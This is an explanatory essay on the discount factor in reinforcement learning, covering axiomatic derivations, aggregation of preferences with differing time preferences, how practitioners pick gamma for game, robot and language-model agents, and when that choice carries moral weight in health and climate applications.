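In both average-reward and discounted methods, a designer chooses the objective. To find out whether a rational agent's goals must take the form of a discounted sum with one fixed γ, decision theorists list conditions that any rational preferences should satisfy, then prove what form those preferences must have. Koopmans did this for streams of consumption, but his axioms, like most later ones, left out chance, and an agent in a Markov decision process often can't be sure what its actions will bring.

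### Seven axioms and a variable factor

In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis gives axioms for an agent that ranks prospects. A prospect is a starting state together with the policy the agent will follow from there. He doesn't use histories, which are records of what happened, because a history leaves out risks that came to nothing. If a climber crosses a loose slope and no rock falls, the history doesn't show how she would have coped with a rockfall. He also assumes preferences don't depend on the date or on earlier events. A designer can arrange this by storing whatever matters about the past in the state.

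In plain words, the axioms are:

1. **Asymmetry:** if the agent prefers A to B, it doesn't also prefer B to A.
2. **Negative transitivity:** if it doesn't prefer A to B and doesn't prefer B to C, it doesn't prefer A to C.
3. **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% brings C either way. The same holds for any other probability above zero.
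4. **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, a gamble between A and C is better than B when C is unlikely enough, and worse than B when A is unlikely enough.
5. **Irrelevance of unrealizable actions:** it makes no difference what a policy would do in situations that can't arise.
6. **Dynamic consistency:** the agent ranks plans for what to do after an action in the same order before and after taking it.
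7. **Horizon continuity:** if the agent follows a plan for n steps and then does something else, the utility approaches that of the full plan as n grows.

The axioms from asymmetry to continuity are the standard ones from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee a utility function U such that the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. Only the zero and the unit of U's scale are arbitrary, as with temperature.

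Dynamic consistency then produces something close to the Bellman equation. Before taking action a in state s, the agent scores each later plan Π by U(s, aΠ). After acting, but before seeing where it has landed, it scores the same plan by the average of U(s′, Π) over the possible next states. The two scores must rank all plans alike, including plans chosen by lottery. Two utility scales that do this can differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, by a constant and a positive multiplier:

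U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)]

The constant R acts as the reward and the multiplier Γ as the discount factor. The argument does not require Γ to be the same for every state and action. The earlier derivation of γᵗ assumed that the weight on a reward depends only on the delay. Here the weight can also depend on what happens before the reward arrives, and the agent still carries out its plans.

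The axioms permit a fixed discount factor, since every ordinary MDP with a fixed γ below 1 satisfies all seven, but they don't require one. Without the horizon continuity axiom, they also don't show that an agent has to discount at all. That axiom rules out an agent that adds up a reward of 1 forever at γ = 1, and Pitis describes it as a mild version of impatience. Someone who thinks δ should be zero could reject it and accept the other six.

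### The cliff walker

Pitis uses an agent that walks forever along the side of a cliff to show what a fixed γ leaves out. There are three parallel paths. The agent can jump down one path at a time but can't climb back up. He assigns these utilities:

| Starting path | Plan | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| High | Stay forever | 50 |
| High | Jump to the middle, then to the low path | 70 |
| High | Stay for one step, then jump twice | 60 |
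| Middle | Stay forever | 0 |
| Middle | Jump to the low path | 80 |
| Middle | Stay for one step, then jump | 70 |
| Low | Stay forever | 100 |

Nothing here looks irrational. But suppose that γ is fixed and that the reward for a step depends only on the path and whether the agent stays or jumps.

1. In the middle, waiting one step before jumping is worth 70 and jumping at once is worth 80. The reward for staying in the middle must therefore be 70 − 80γ.
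2. By the same reasoning, the reward for staying on the high path must be 60 − 70γ.
3. Staying forever is worth the reward for one step divided by 1 − γ. The middle path therefore comes out ahead of the high path by [(70 − 80γ) − (60 − 70γ)]/(1 − γ) = 10.

At every γ below 1, staying in the middle forever is worth 10 more than staying high forever, though it should be worth 50 less. At γ = 0.9, staying in the middle is worth −20 and staying high is worth −30.

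The utilities fit the axioms if the discount factor can vary from move to move. Staying high can have a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5, so staying high forever has a utility of 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50. Staying in the middle can have a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875, and every other move can have a factor of 0.9.

A fixed γ of 0.9 could also produce these utilities if rewards depended on the past. The reward for staying high would have to fall from 25 to 13.9 and then 7.7 as the agent walked on, and all later rewards would have to shrink in proportion. But three states would then no longer be enough, because the agent would have to remember how long it had been on the high path.

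The factor can even be above 1. Suppose an agent that tries to stay on the high path trips half the time and slides to the middle, from where it jumps to the low path. If staying has a reward of 25 and a factor of 1.2, the utility U of always trying to stay satisfies

U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80)

and so U = 182.5. The sum is finite because the agent has only a half chance of staying up each time, and 1.2 × 0.5 is less than 1.

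R. F. Meyer in 1976 and L. G. Epstein in 1983 derived similar equations in which the discount factor could not exceed 1. They assumed that every sequence of steps has a bounded utility, including one that repeats the same step forever. Pitis objects that many such sequences can't occur. For example, a chess player has no reason to evaluate a game in which White plays the same pawn move over and over.

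### Any γ can explain the best behaviour

A designer who only wants the best policy can still use a fixed factor, and any factor will do. Let U*(s, a) be the utility of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and U*(s′) the utility of acting optimally from the next state. For any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, Pitis defines a new reward:

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)]

If we add γE[U*(s′)] back, as the Bellman equation does, we recover U*(s, a). So the optimal values are the true utilities, and the same policy is best. For the cliff, the new rewards are:

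| Move | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay high | 60 | 25 | −3 |
| Jump from high to middle | 70 | 30 | −2 |
| Stay in the middle | 70 | 30 | −2 |
| Jump from middle to low | 80 | 30 | −10 |
| Stay low | 100 | 50 | 10 |

An agent with γ = 0 considers only the next reward, yet it jumps down to the low path as quickly as an agent with γ = 0.9, because the rewards in the first column already include the full value of the future.

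Optimal behaviour alone therefore can't reveal an agent's time preference. If we know the bus manager's profits, we can infer from the replacement of worn engines that γ is at least about 0.61. Without the profits, we can infer nothing about γ, because a manager with γ = 0 would also replace a worn engine if the reward were 4.31 for replacing it and 4.08 for keeping it. These are the full values of those choices at γ = 0.9. This is a bigger problem for economists than for engineers. Economists, as Rawat explains, try to recover preferences from behaviour, whereas engineers typically take the objective as given.

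### Why imperfect policies can still be misranked

The new rewards guarantee the right values only for optimal behaviour. An agent that hasn't found the best policy has to compare worse ones, and the new rewards can still rank these wrongly, as the cliff example shows. From the high path, staying forever has a true utility of 50. With the variable factors above, jumping to the middle and staying there has a true utility of −2. But under the new rewards, the second plan is better by 10 at every γ.

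Pitis derives a formula that relates the true loss from a poor policy to the loss measured with the new rewards. For a policy of staying on one path forever, it reduces to

true loss = measured loss × (1 − γ)/(1 − Γ)

At γ = 0.9, staying forever has a measured loss of 100 on both the high path and the middle path. The true loss is 20 on the high path, where Γ is 0.5, and 80 on the middle path, where Γ is 0.875. A smaller measured loss therefore doesn't guarantee a smaller true loss.

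The same problem can affect an agent that optimises perfectly if its world changes. If a rockfall closes the low path, staying high becomes the best plan, but an agent with the new rewards jumps to the middle whatever its γ, because those rewards still include the value of reaching the low path. A designer also needs to know the optimal utilities to calculate the rewards, which means solving the problem before the agent does.

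As alternatives, Pitis suggests giving the agent the variable factor along with the reward, or letting it choose among broad goals and then use a separate fixed-γ problem to pursue the chosen one. He admits that a variable factor would be hard to specify. Raising the factor from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant reward by over 10%.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can understand every goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) examines when this is true. It starts from preferences over finite histories of observations and actions, which Pitis avoided, and assumes the same von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity.

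Those conditions alone make the hypothesis trivially true, because we can define the reward for each step as the change in utility it brings. But this reward may depend on the entire history. To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, each step t has a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, and putting the step before two possible futures multiplies the difference in their values by γ(t).

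The axiom is stated using lotteries. Suppose one future is worth 10 and another 2, and a step of waiting has no reward and a discount factor of 0.5. Each lottery gives the agent a two-thirds chance of one future after the wait and a one-third chance of the other immediately. If the better future is delayed, the lottery is worth ⅔ × 5 + ⅓ × 2 = 4. If the worse future is delayed, it is worth ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 10 = 4. The agent is indifferent between the two lotteries, as the axiom requires. With a discount factor of 1, the two futures would have equal chances, and the agent would be indifferent to which one was delayed.

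Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms hold exactly when utility has the form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where h is the rest of the history. As in Pitis's equation, the factor can vary from step to step. The upper limit of 1 is part of the axiom and doesn't follow from the others. Without it, the axiom is equivalent to a simpler condition, that putting the same step in front of two futures never changes which is better.

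Their treatment of endless tasks is more favourable to people who reject discounting. It ranks one policy above another if, from some length onwards, the first policy's histories are always at least as good. This resembles the overtaking criterion and doesn't require horizon continuity, so γ(t) can be 1 at every step of an endless task. A stronger condition called additivity, proposed by Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh, requires γ(t) to be 1. Under additivity, earlier steps never affect how much later differences matter. Whether a rational agent discounts therefore depends on which of these conditions one accepts, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't settle it.

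The designer can also do the discounting instead of the agent. Bowling and colleagues describe a designer who multiplies each reward by the appropriate discount factors before passing it to the agent. The agent then maximises a plain sum of the rewards it receives, although the goal behind them includes discounting.

Some goals violate the axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis rules out goals with incomparable or incommensurable outcomes. For example, someone may be unable to rank justice against mercy without regarding them as equally good. Dislike of risk can also conflict with the axioms. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it strongly dislikes variation in its total, it chooses the number it didn't receive. Its best choice depends on the past, so a reward based only on the latest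 step can't produce it. A designer can solve this by adding the earlier reward to the state.

### Two aims with different discount factors

The axioms so far concern one set of preferences. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, asks what happens when an agent has several aims or serves several people. In his example, someone chooses each day between work and play. Play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5. Work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. If we add up the two values, four possible plans compare as follows:

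| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 0.5/(1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0.3/(1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Today, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. Judged from today, play tomorrow is worth 0.25 and work tomorrow 0.27. But the next day, play is again worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so the person plays again. The person ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table, even though each aim has a constant discount factor and would cause no reversals by itself.

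Pitis proves that no way of combining preferences can avoid this while meeting a few modest conditions. Consider a household robot that serves Alice and Bob, whose preferences each satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency. The conditions are:

- The robot's combined preferences satisfy the same axioms.
- If Alice and Bob are both indifferent between two prospects, so is the robot.
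- The method works whatever Alice's and Bob's preferences are, including when their discount factors differ.
- Alice's preferences and Bob's can each make a difference to the result.

The theorem also needs at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two. Let γ₁ and γ₂ be Alice's and Bob's factors and γ₀ the robot's. The core of the proof is short:

1. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the robot's value for any prospect must be a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's values, plus a constant. The weights, w₁ and w₂, are the same in every state.
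2. Take two plans for what to do after some action. Suppose Alice finds them equally good, while Bob values one of them D more than the other.
3. Before the action, Bob values the difference at γ₂D, so the robot values it at w₂γ₂D.
4. After the action, the robot values the difference at w₂D. Discounting this by its own factor gives a value of γ₀w₂D before the action. The two results agree only if γ₀ = γ₂.
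5. If we swap Alice and Bob, the same argument gives γ₀ = γ₁. So the robot can't meet the conditions unless Alice and Bob have the same discount factor.

### Weights that remember the past

The proof assumes that the weights stay the same after the action. Pitis avoids the contradiction by letting them depend on history. After each step, the robot multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor and divides the result by γ₀. Bob's weight after the action is then w₂γ₂/γ₀, and both calculations give w₂γ₂D.

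In the example of work and play, suppose both weights start at 1 and γ₀ is 1. After a day, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Play is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the person goes to work as planned. The agent needs to store only one extra number per aim, rather than its whole history.

The reward for the same action in the same state now changes with time, so an MDP with the original states can no longer represent it. Play is also discounted more heavily than work, so after ten days it has less than 0.3% of the weight of work.

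### What economists found

Economists had reached similar results for groups that choose how much to consume over time. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, give the example of a couple, Constantine and Patience, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. Adding their values together, 10 units of utility for each of them today are worth 20, and 15 units each tomorrow are worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so the couple takes the 10 today. If both options are moved a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, and the couple prefers to wait for the 15.

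Jackson and Yariv prove that any time-consistent method of group choice that respects unanimous preferences must follow one member's preferences. Majority voting doesn't solve the problem, because over a rich enough set of options it can produce cycles, in which each option loses to another.

Differences in life expectancy are also a reason to expect different discount factors within a household. One study of Canadian couples suggested that the wife of a 65-year-old man could expect to live about 50% longer than he could. The spouses' discount factors may differ because they have different chances of being alive to enjoy the money, not because they disagree about whether later welfare matters.

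Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, considers groups whose members can each have their own stream of consumption, whereas Jackson and Yariv require members to share at least some consumption. He finds that group preferences that respect unanimity can ignore the past and still be consistent only if individual utilities are additive and social welfare is a weighted sum of them. For the group's preferences to be stationary as well, everyone must have the same constant discount rate. Pitis extends the problem to agents that choose policies under uncertainty, with discount factors that may vary by state and action.

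But Jackson and Yariv's result assumes time invariance, which a group can give up to stay consistent. Millner and Heal (2018) work out the weights this requires in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*. Each member's weight must be multiplied by that member's discount factor every period, essentially as in Pitis's solution. After one day, Constantine's weight is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8. Then 10 units now are worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 13, and 15 units tomorrow are worth 0.5 × 7.5 + 0.8 × 12 = 13.35, so the couple waits as planned.

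Whether the weights should shrink is a moral question. In an earlier version of the paper, Millner and Heal imagine 60-year-old twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune. Ten years later, Ada has spent much more than Bertha. A planner who then applied equal weights again would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Most people would find this unfair, which supports sticking to the original plan and letting Ada's weight shrink.

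Their other example is a country that finds enough oil to last for generations. Each generation decides how much to extract, and later generations never agreed to the first plan. Millner and Heal expect each generation to apply its own weights afresh, but they don't claim this would be right.

### Early and late decision makers

Shrinking weights make the agent consistent by giving the first decision maker control over all later decisions. Pitis thinks this is a strong argument against using dynamic consistency to set policy over long periods, because preferences change and nobody should be bound by their ancestors' preferences. He also rejects the opposite extreme of choosing the fixed policy with the best long-run average value. In his example, that policy is to work forever, even though playing on the first day would raise the first decision maker's value from 3.00 to 3.20 without hurting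 anyone later.

His compromise is for the first decision maker to control a limited number of steps and then hand over to the next, who would start again with fresh weights. This relies on a discounter caring little about the distant future. One day of play followed by 30 days of work is worth about 3.09 to the first decision maker, even if nothing after that has any value. The drawback is that each new decision maker would begin with a day of play.

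Pitis prefers to let the influence of the past fade gradually, which he calls historical discounting:

new weight = η × (old weight × own factor/γ₀) + (1 − η) × fresh weight

With η = 1, the first decision maker stays in control forever, and with η = 0, each decision maker ignores the past. To test values in between, he supposes that over the first ten days the person gradually comes to value play only when it happens at most once every ten days.

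| η | What the agent does | Value to the first decision maker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.98, the first decision maker gets 99.9% of the highest possible value, and the new preferences still take over in the end.

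Pitis leaves open how to set γ₀, the discount factor of the combined preferences, and calls this a normative question. One could use the highest individual factor, rescale the weights so that they always add up to 1, or ask how someone would compare prospects with different histories without knowing which history was their own. He warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

The choice of γ₀ makes no difference to the work-and-play agent when η = 1, because γ₀ changes both weights by the same proportion. With historical discounting, it can change what the agent does. For example, with the original preferences and η = 0.65, the agent plays for three days and then works forever if γ₀ is 0.9, but plays forever if γ₀ is 1.

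Pitis also asks whether there is an objective time preference that everyone should have. If so, the robot could use it for both Alice and Bob, and the impossibility would disappear. Sidgwick's view that welfare counts equally whenever it comes would supply one, a discount factor of 1. But the robot would then serve Alice and Bob's welfare as Sidgwick understood it, and would sometimes have to override the preferences they express.

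## How do practitioners set the discount factor, and when is it a moral choice?

No axiom determines the discount factor γ, so practitioners have to choose it. Their choice is often poor evidence of how they value the future, because researchers routinely train an agent to maximize one sum of rewards and evaluate it on a different one.

### Training on one sum and scoring another

DeepMind's DQN, which learned to play Atari games in 2015, used γ = 0.99 and acted about 15 times a second, so a point scored a minute later had a weight of about 0.0001. DeepMind still reported the ordinary game score, in which a late point counts as much as an early one.

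OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 as it trained OpenAI Five, its system for the team game Dota 2. The system acted 7.5 times a second, so the change lengthened the half-life of a reward from 46 seconds to about five minutes. Matches lasted about 45 minutes, so even with the higher γ, a reward at the end of a match had only about 0.2% of its full weight at the start, although the aim was to win matches.

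Agent57, which DeepMind published in 2020, was the first agent to beat a human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari collection. It learned a family of policies with discount factors from 0.99 to 0.9999. A separate learning rule chose among these policies according to the undiscounted score each one earned, so γ was a setting used to raise that score.

Tang, Rowland and colleagues point out in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (2021) that in most applications researchers care about the undiscounted return. Many simulated-robot tasks run for 1,000 steps, but the usual γ is 0.99. If every step brings the same reward, the first 100 steps supply 10% of the undiscounted return but 63% of the discounted sum. Raising γ to 0.999 would narrow this gap, but it rarely works well. Tang and colleagues suspect that the estimates become too noisy, or that the values of different actions become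 too close to tell apart.

One proposed method estimates the value at a high discount factor γ′ by starting with the value at a lower factor γ and adding correction terms. Each term is computed by treating the previous one as a stream of rewards. Every added term multiplies the bound on the error by (γ′ − γ)/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.99 and γ′ is 0.999, that ratio is 0.9, so the bound shrinks slowly, and each term can also add noise. In a small test with factors of 0.2 and 0.8, an intermediate number of terms gave the best estimates from sampled data.

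### Why language models use γ = 1

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, each step is usually one token, a word or piece of a word. Often the only reward comes at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for these models set γ = 1 and that researchers rarely explore other values. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) also calls γ = 1 common practice, and *TPPO* (2026) uses it in its main experiments.

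A language model's answers end, so the sum of rewards is finite without discounting. At γ = 1, every token of a correct answer gets the same return, however long the answer is. With a lower factor, the return shrinks as the answer grows. Suppose a model can give a 1,000-token answer that is right 40% of the time, or reason for 2,000 tokens and be right 90% of the time. At γ = 0.999, the short answer is worth 0.4 × 0.368 = 0.15 and the long one 0.9 × 0.135 = 0.12, so training favours the less accurate one. The long answer has the higher value only when γ is above about 0.9992. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) explains the usual choice of γ = 1 as a way to avoid penalising long completions.

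Training can still treat delays differently when γ is 1, because many of these methods keep λ, the parameter that sets how far an estimate relies on observed rewards. *TPPO* shows that a λ below 1 weakens the signal that an early token gets from the final reward. At λ = 0, a token's credit before the last step is the change in predicted value from one token to the next. Developers can therefore reduce noise by lowering λ, without changing the stated goal.

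Some researchers discount to get shorter answers. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, smaller factors reliably shortened a model's answers to school mathematics problems but could make them less accurate. For the main comparison, the researchers therefore chose the discounted setting with the shortest answers among those that matched or beat the undiscounted run's accuracy in training. *GEM* (2025) trained a model to guess a number from 1 to 50, with the model told "higher" or "lower" after each guess. Smaller factors moved the model towards the best strategy of halving the range each time, which takes about 5.6 guesses.

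On longer tasks, the same pressure can do harm. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, trained agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that involve several applications. Their method rewards an agent for final success and also credits each turn for the progress it makes. They compared two discount factors per turn at three model sizes, with three training runs for each setting:

| Model size (parameters) | Tasks completed, γ = 0.95 | Tasks completed, γ = 1 |
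|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| 9 billion | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| 35 billion | 65.1% | 78.7% |

Ma and colleagues call the effect of discounting a "length tax." At γ = 0.95, the opening turn of a successful 40-turn attempt gets 14% of the final reward, while the opening turn of a successful 20-turn attempt gets 38%. The model therefore learns to finish sooner. When trained with discounting, the 4-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter models made attempts that were 9% and 20% shorter than with a standard undiscounted method. Accuracy also fell, mostly on medium and hard tasks, which need more steps.

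Extra turns are wasteful in the guessing game but necessary in a hard AppWorld task, and a γ below 1 penalizes them in both. That penalty can be reasonable, since computing costs money, but it has nothing to do with whether later welfare matters less.

### The discount that the code leaves out

Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, provide another clue to what practitioners are after. They change the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. For the discounted return, the correct direction is the expected sum, over all steps t, of

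γᵗ × (direction that makes action Aₜ more likely) × Q(Sₜ, Aₜ)

Q is the discounted return that the agent expects after taking the action, so γ appears twice. Inside Q, it discounts the rewards that follow an action. Outside Q, the factor γᵗ gives less weight to decisions made later in the episode. Common implementations keep the discount inside Q but omit γᵗ.

This habit has practical reasons. At γ = 0.99, a decision at step 500 would have less than 1% of the weight of the first, so the agent would learn very little from most of its data. *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction* (2019) suggests that this waste may explain the habit, and *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023) cites stability and lower variance.

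Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that there is in general no quantity that the shortened formula maximises. In a version of their example, an agent goes through a door with probability p, and otherwise the episode ends. Behind the door, it presses a button with probability q and gets a reward of 1. The discounted return is γpq. Its slope is γq with respect to p and γp with respect to q, but the shortened formula gives γq and p.

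Suppose γ is 0.9 and training raises both probabilities from 0.5 to 0.9. If the two slopes were the slopes of some objective, the total gain would be the same whichever probability rose first, just as the height of a hill doesn't depend on the path to the top.

- If p rises first, the gain is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.540.
- If q rises first, the gain is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.524.

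The totals differ, so no objective has these slopes. With the missing γ restored, both routes give 0.504.

In another of their examples, the shortened update leads to the worst possible policy. The agent has a single parameter and must favour the same action, A or B, in every state. In the first state, A brings 1 and B brings −1. In the second, A brings −2 and then 100, while B brings 2 and then −100. Always choosing A earns 99 in total, and always choosing B earns −99. With γ = 0, an agent that truly discounts counts only the first reward, so it also chooses A. But the shortened update gives both states equal weight and leaves out the later ±100. B's advantage of 4 in the second state then outweighs A's advantage of 2 in the first, so training settles on B.

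Nota and Thomas then checked the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library. All eight left out the outer discount, and only one of the original papers pointed this out. Two papers made false statements about gradients. The paper on SAC, one of the algorithms tested on simulated robots above, said that such methods optimise average reward, but the work it cited supports this only under a special condition.

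Tang and colleagues offer a partial defence of the shortcut. They show that for tasks that end, the undiscounted value of a starting state x₀ is

V₁(x₀) = V_γ(x₀) + (1 − γ) × E[V_γ(x₁) + V_γ(x₂) + …]

Changing the policy affects this sum by changing the discounted values and which states the agent visits. The shortened update includes only the effect on values. In the door example, the undiscounted slopes are q and p, while the shortened update gives γq and p, so it misses only a tenth of the benefit of going through the door more often. The defence holds only if the task reaches a true final state or, when a clock stops the task, the agent's state includes the time.

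A designer who thought later rewards mattered less would want γᵗ in the formula. Without it, late decisions count no less than early ones, and γ only limits how far ahead of each decision the agent looks for consequences. Learning is still discounted, because at γ = 0.99 the agent gives a decision almost no credit for what happens 1,000 steps later. Nota and Thomas warn that their theorem covers the simplest form of the update, while complete algorithms add other changes. Why leaving out γᵗ works so well in practice is an open question.

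### The same number over different steps

We can interpret γ as a time preference only if we know how long a step lasts. For a pure rate of time preference of δ a year and steps of Δ years, the matching discount factor is e^(−δΔ). The table compares the common choice of γ = 0.99 with the factor that matches Stern's pure rate of 0.1% a year.

| Length of a step | Weight after one year at γ = 0.99 | γ that matches 0.1% a year |
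|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| 1 year | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 1 week | 0.59 | 0.99998 |
| 1 day | 0.0255 | 0.999997 |
| 1 hour | about 10⁻³⁸ | 0.9999999 |

With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a reward a year away gets about 2.5% of the weight of an immediate one. No economist in the surveys above recommended discounting nearly that steeply. An engineer who shares Stern's view and whose agent acts daily would need a factor of about 0.999997, which gives an effective horizon of 365,000 steps. The agents in the experiments above had trouble learning at far shorter horizons. It would probably be easier to use longer steps, or to train with a lower factor and judge the result by a separate standard.

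With language models, a step may not measure time. *VETTA* (2026) trains agents over several turns of interaction and uses separate discount factors for turns and tokens. If a turn has 500 tokens, a factor of 0.99 per turn equals about 0.99998 per token, while 0.99 per token would leave less than 1% of the weight after a single turn. The token count excludes whatever the environment returns between turns, so a longer answer adds to the per-token discount but a tool that runs overnight does not.

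### Why a fixed factor persists

The best-supported explanation for a fixed γ is convenience. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, note that researchers still model people with exponential discounting, despite strong behavioural evidence for hyperbolic discounting, because most of the field's tools depend on the Bellman equation. Convenience doesn't explain why γ is 0.99 in one field and 1 in another.

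Tuning results explain some of that difference. Tang and colleagues found that a γ of 0.999 did poorly on simulated robots, and Wan and colleagues found the same in most of their tests. But Ma and colleagues found that 1 did better than 0.95 for language-model agents. All three groups compared values of γ directly and judged them by a measure that doesn't include γ. However, each covered only a few tasks and values, so their results can't show that a field has settled on the best number.

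Some evidence suggests, but does not prove, that researchers also inherit defaults. Ma and colleagues say that the developers of GiGPO, an earlier method for training agents, adopted a discount factor of 0.95 without testing alternatives. Seven out of eight papers do not mention the missing outer discount, which also suggests that people copy each other's code.

Comparability is a plausible reason for keeping the default γ, but it has the weakest support. A researcher who changes the algorithm and γ together can't tell which of them improved the score. That is a good reason to leave γ alone, but it doesn't show that researchers do so for this reason. Keeping each method's default can also distort a comparison. In the main results of *ProCredit*, GiGPO ran at its default of 0.95 and the new method at 1. With the largest model, GiGPO completed 57% of the tasks at its default and 74% when Ma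 and colleagues set γ to 1, so most of its apparent weakness came from γ.

None of these explanations involves a belief that later rewards are worth less.

### When the moral objections apply

According to the case for impartiality, people's welfare should not count for less because of when it occurs. This argument applies to a particular γ only if the reward represents people's welfare and the agent's actions have effects that outlast its horizon. If everything that matters happens within ten steps, a discount factor of 0.99 removes less than a tenth of any reward.

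Finally, γ has to shape the evaluation someone uses to choose a policy. If the evaluation doesn't discount, a low γ in training may still produce a short-sighted policy, but that policy fails by the designer's own standard. The designer can detect the failure only if the evaluation runs long enough, because everything that happens after it ends gets a weight of zero.

Setting the discount factor for an Atari agent is not a moral choice, because nobody is worse off when late points count for less. This is true even though the agent's actions often have effects beyond its horizon and a low γ may lower its score.

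A health intervention is harder to classify because it can involve two discount factors. Moore and colleagues study an app that nudges a person towards a goal, such as daily physiotherapy, when something easier and more immediate, such as television, competes with it. The app has to predict when she will give in, so it needs a model of her impatience.

Suppose an app's user discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.5 per day. Her goal is worth 1 and is four days away, and television is worth 0.3 and is one day away. She values the goal at 1/3 = 0.33 and television at 0.3/1.5 = 0.20, so she doesn't need a nudge toward the goal. An app that models her with a constant daily discount factor of e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, values the goal at 0.14 and television at 0.18, so it nudges her unnecessarily. It won't overestimate her patience, because her discount rate, k/(1 + kt), is never above k.

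For a class of simplified problems, Moore and colleagues proved that an app using this factor never misses a necessary nudge, as long as it assumes that nudges are fully effective. They also derived a higher factor that keeps this guarantee and causes fewer needless nudges. They then used small problems with simulated users to test apps that had to learn how users' situations change. Fixed exponential models did better than hyperbolic ones, even though the users discounted hyperbolically. The hyperbolic models predicted users' values more accurately but led the apps to miss more necessary nudges.

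In this model, the user's γ only describes her, perhaps inaccurately. The app's own discount factor expresses a view about how much her future matters, if the app's reward stands for her health. At 0.99 per day, a working knee a year from now would count for 2.5% as much as one today. The designer would be imposing that preference on her, unless a trial judged the app by her health a year later without discounting. When the tradeoff is within one life, a simple remedy is to ask her. Even then, designing an app to make people more patient assumes that their impatience is a mistake, and Callender thinks it often isn't.

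We can't ask most of the people affected by climate policy. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) makes this point about future generations and concludes that the discount rate is a choice researchers make. Two simulations that train agents by reinforcement learning show where researchers make this choice.

In RICE-N, which Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *AI for Global Climate Cooperation*, introduced, each agent is a region that sets its own savings, trade and emission cuts, for example every five years. Its reward is

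(population) × (consumption per head)^(1 − α)/(1 − α)

This is a standard measure of welfare, and α plays the same role as η in the Ramsey formula, so the reward already accounts for people getting richer. Any γ below 1 therefore expresses pure time preference, unless it represents the risk of extinction. Zhang and colleagues say that real governments often change their discount factors when the administration changes. Because there is no consensus, Zhang and colleagues use the same discount factor for every region.

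They score the outcomes on separate indices of warming and economic output and decline to say which combination is best. Here γ is part of a prediction about how self-interested governments behave, so a wrong value would make the prediction wrong. The moral objection applies if somebody treats the agents' discounted returns as a measure of how good the outcome is.

*Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Biswas, Osika and colleagues, 2025) describes JUSTICE, which runs in yearly steps from 2015 to 2300 with twelve regions as agents. It applies the same γ to two rewards, world economic output and the inverse of global warming. Output is money rather than welfare, so a designer could defend some discount on it because later people will probably be richer. That argument doesn't carry over directly to temperature.

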